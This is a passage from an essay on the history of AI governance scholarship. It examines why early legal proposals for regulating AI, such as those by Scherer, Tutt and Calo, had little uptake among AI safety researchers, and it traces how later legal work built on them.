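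In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Yonathan Arbel, Matthew Tokson and Albert Lin complained that legal scholarship had offered little to lawmakers worried about AI's largest risks. They argued that governments should regulate the technology itself as well as its individual uses. Eight years earlier, Scherer had complained of a "dearth" of scholarship on regulating AI. The newer criticism is fair about catastrophic risks, which few law professors had studied, but less fair about regulating the technology as a whole, because the agencies Scherer and Tutt proposed would both have done that.

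Judging by their arguments, the later works differ in what they took from the earlier scholarship. Weil continues the discussion of liability that Vladeck and Scherer began and tries to fix its main weakness. Arbel, Tokson and Lin return to Tutt's question of whether to regulate algorithms or their uses. Like Salib and Goldstein, O'Keefe and his co-authors ask how to govern a machine that can understand a legal duty or respond to a legal incentive. The scholars of 2014 to 2017 mostly set that question aside as science fiction.

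### Why so little carried over

One possible explanation is that the two groups published in different places. Legal scholars wrote long articles for law reviews, while safety researchers wrote conference papers, technical reports and blog posts. Wallach found at his workshops that experts generally knew the people in their own field but not those working on similar problems in other fields. He had also noticed that few people at the Puerto Rico conference worked on machine ethics or the safety of complex systems, and concluded that the organisers either knew little about those fields or did not consider them a priority.

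This may explain why an individual researcher such as Asaro missed an article, but it explains little about the community's leaders. They had invited Calo and Vladeck to speak and cited both of Calo's papers within a year of the first drafts. Dewey and Muehlhauser had read Scherer's article before publication.

Doubt about early regulation probably mattered more. In 2015 safety researchers were trying to win the trust of people who built AI. Russell and colleagues complain that critics had called their agenda "anti-AI". Demanding licences would have made that label harder to dispute. The Hastings workshops kept binding law as a last resort. Even in 2023, Anderljung and colleagues described a difficult choice between acting early enough to prevent the worst harms and waiting to learn what those harms would be. Not everyone was reluctant, since Musk had called for regulatory oversight in 2014.

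The community also regarded its central problem as technical. If nobody knew how to make a very capable system safe, a law requiring safe systems would not help much. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, covers the kind of question that attracted researchers, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase when nobody has told it not to. Some researchers saw even the legal questions as technical. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a technical research agenda, suggests viewing the law and ethics part of the 2015 priorities as problems about how several people can delegate tasks to AI systems.

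The focus on technical work was reasonable in 2015, when the feared systems did not exist and a regulator would have had few tests to require. But it left out Scherer's point that companies may need a legal reason to adopt a safety method.

The AI safety community took little from the legal work partly because the work offered little help with superintelligence. Vladeck and Calo, the two writers whom Russell and colleagues cited, offered almost none. Scherer's article offered more, but it relied mainly on liability, which is a weak deterrent to the disasters that the community feared.

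Events since 2023 suggest that timing and subject mattered more than the fact that the two fields published in different journals. Once governments began to consider rules for advanced AI, safety researchers quickly found lawyers to work with, and lawyers began to write about catastrophe, even though lawyers still publish largely in law reviews and safety researchers mostly publish elsewhere.
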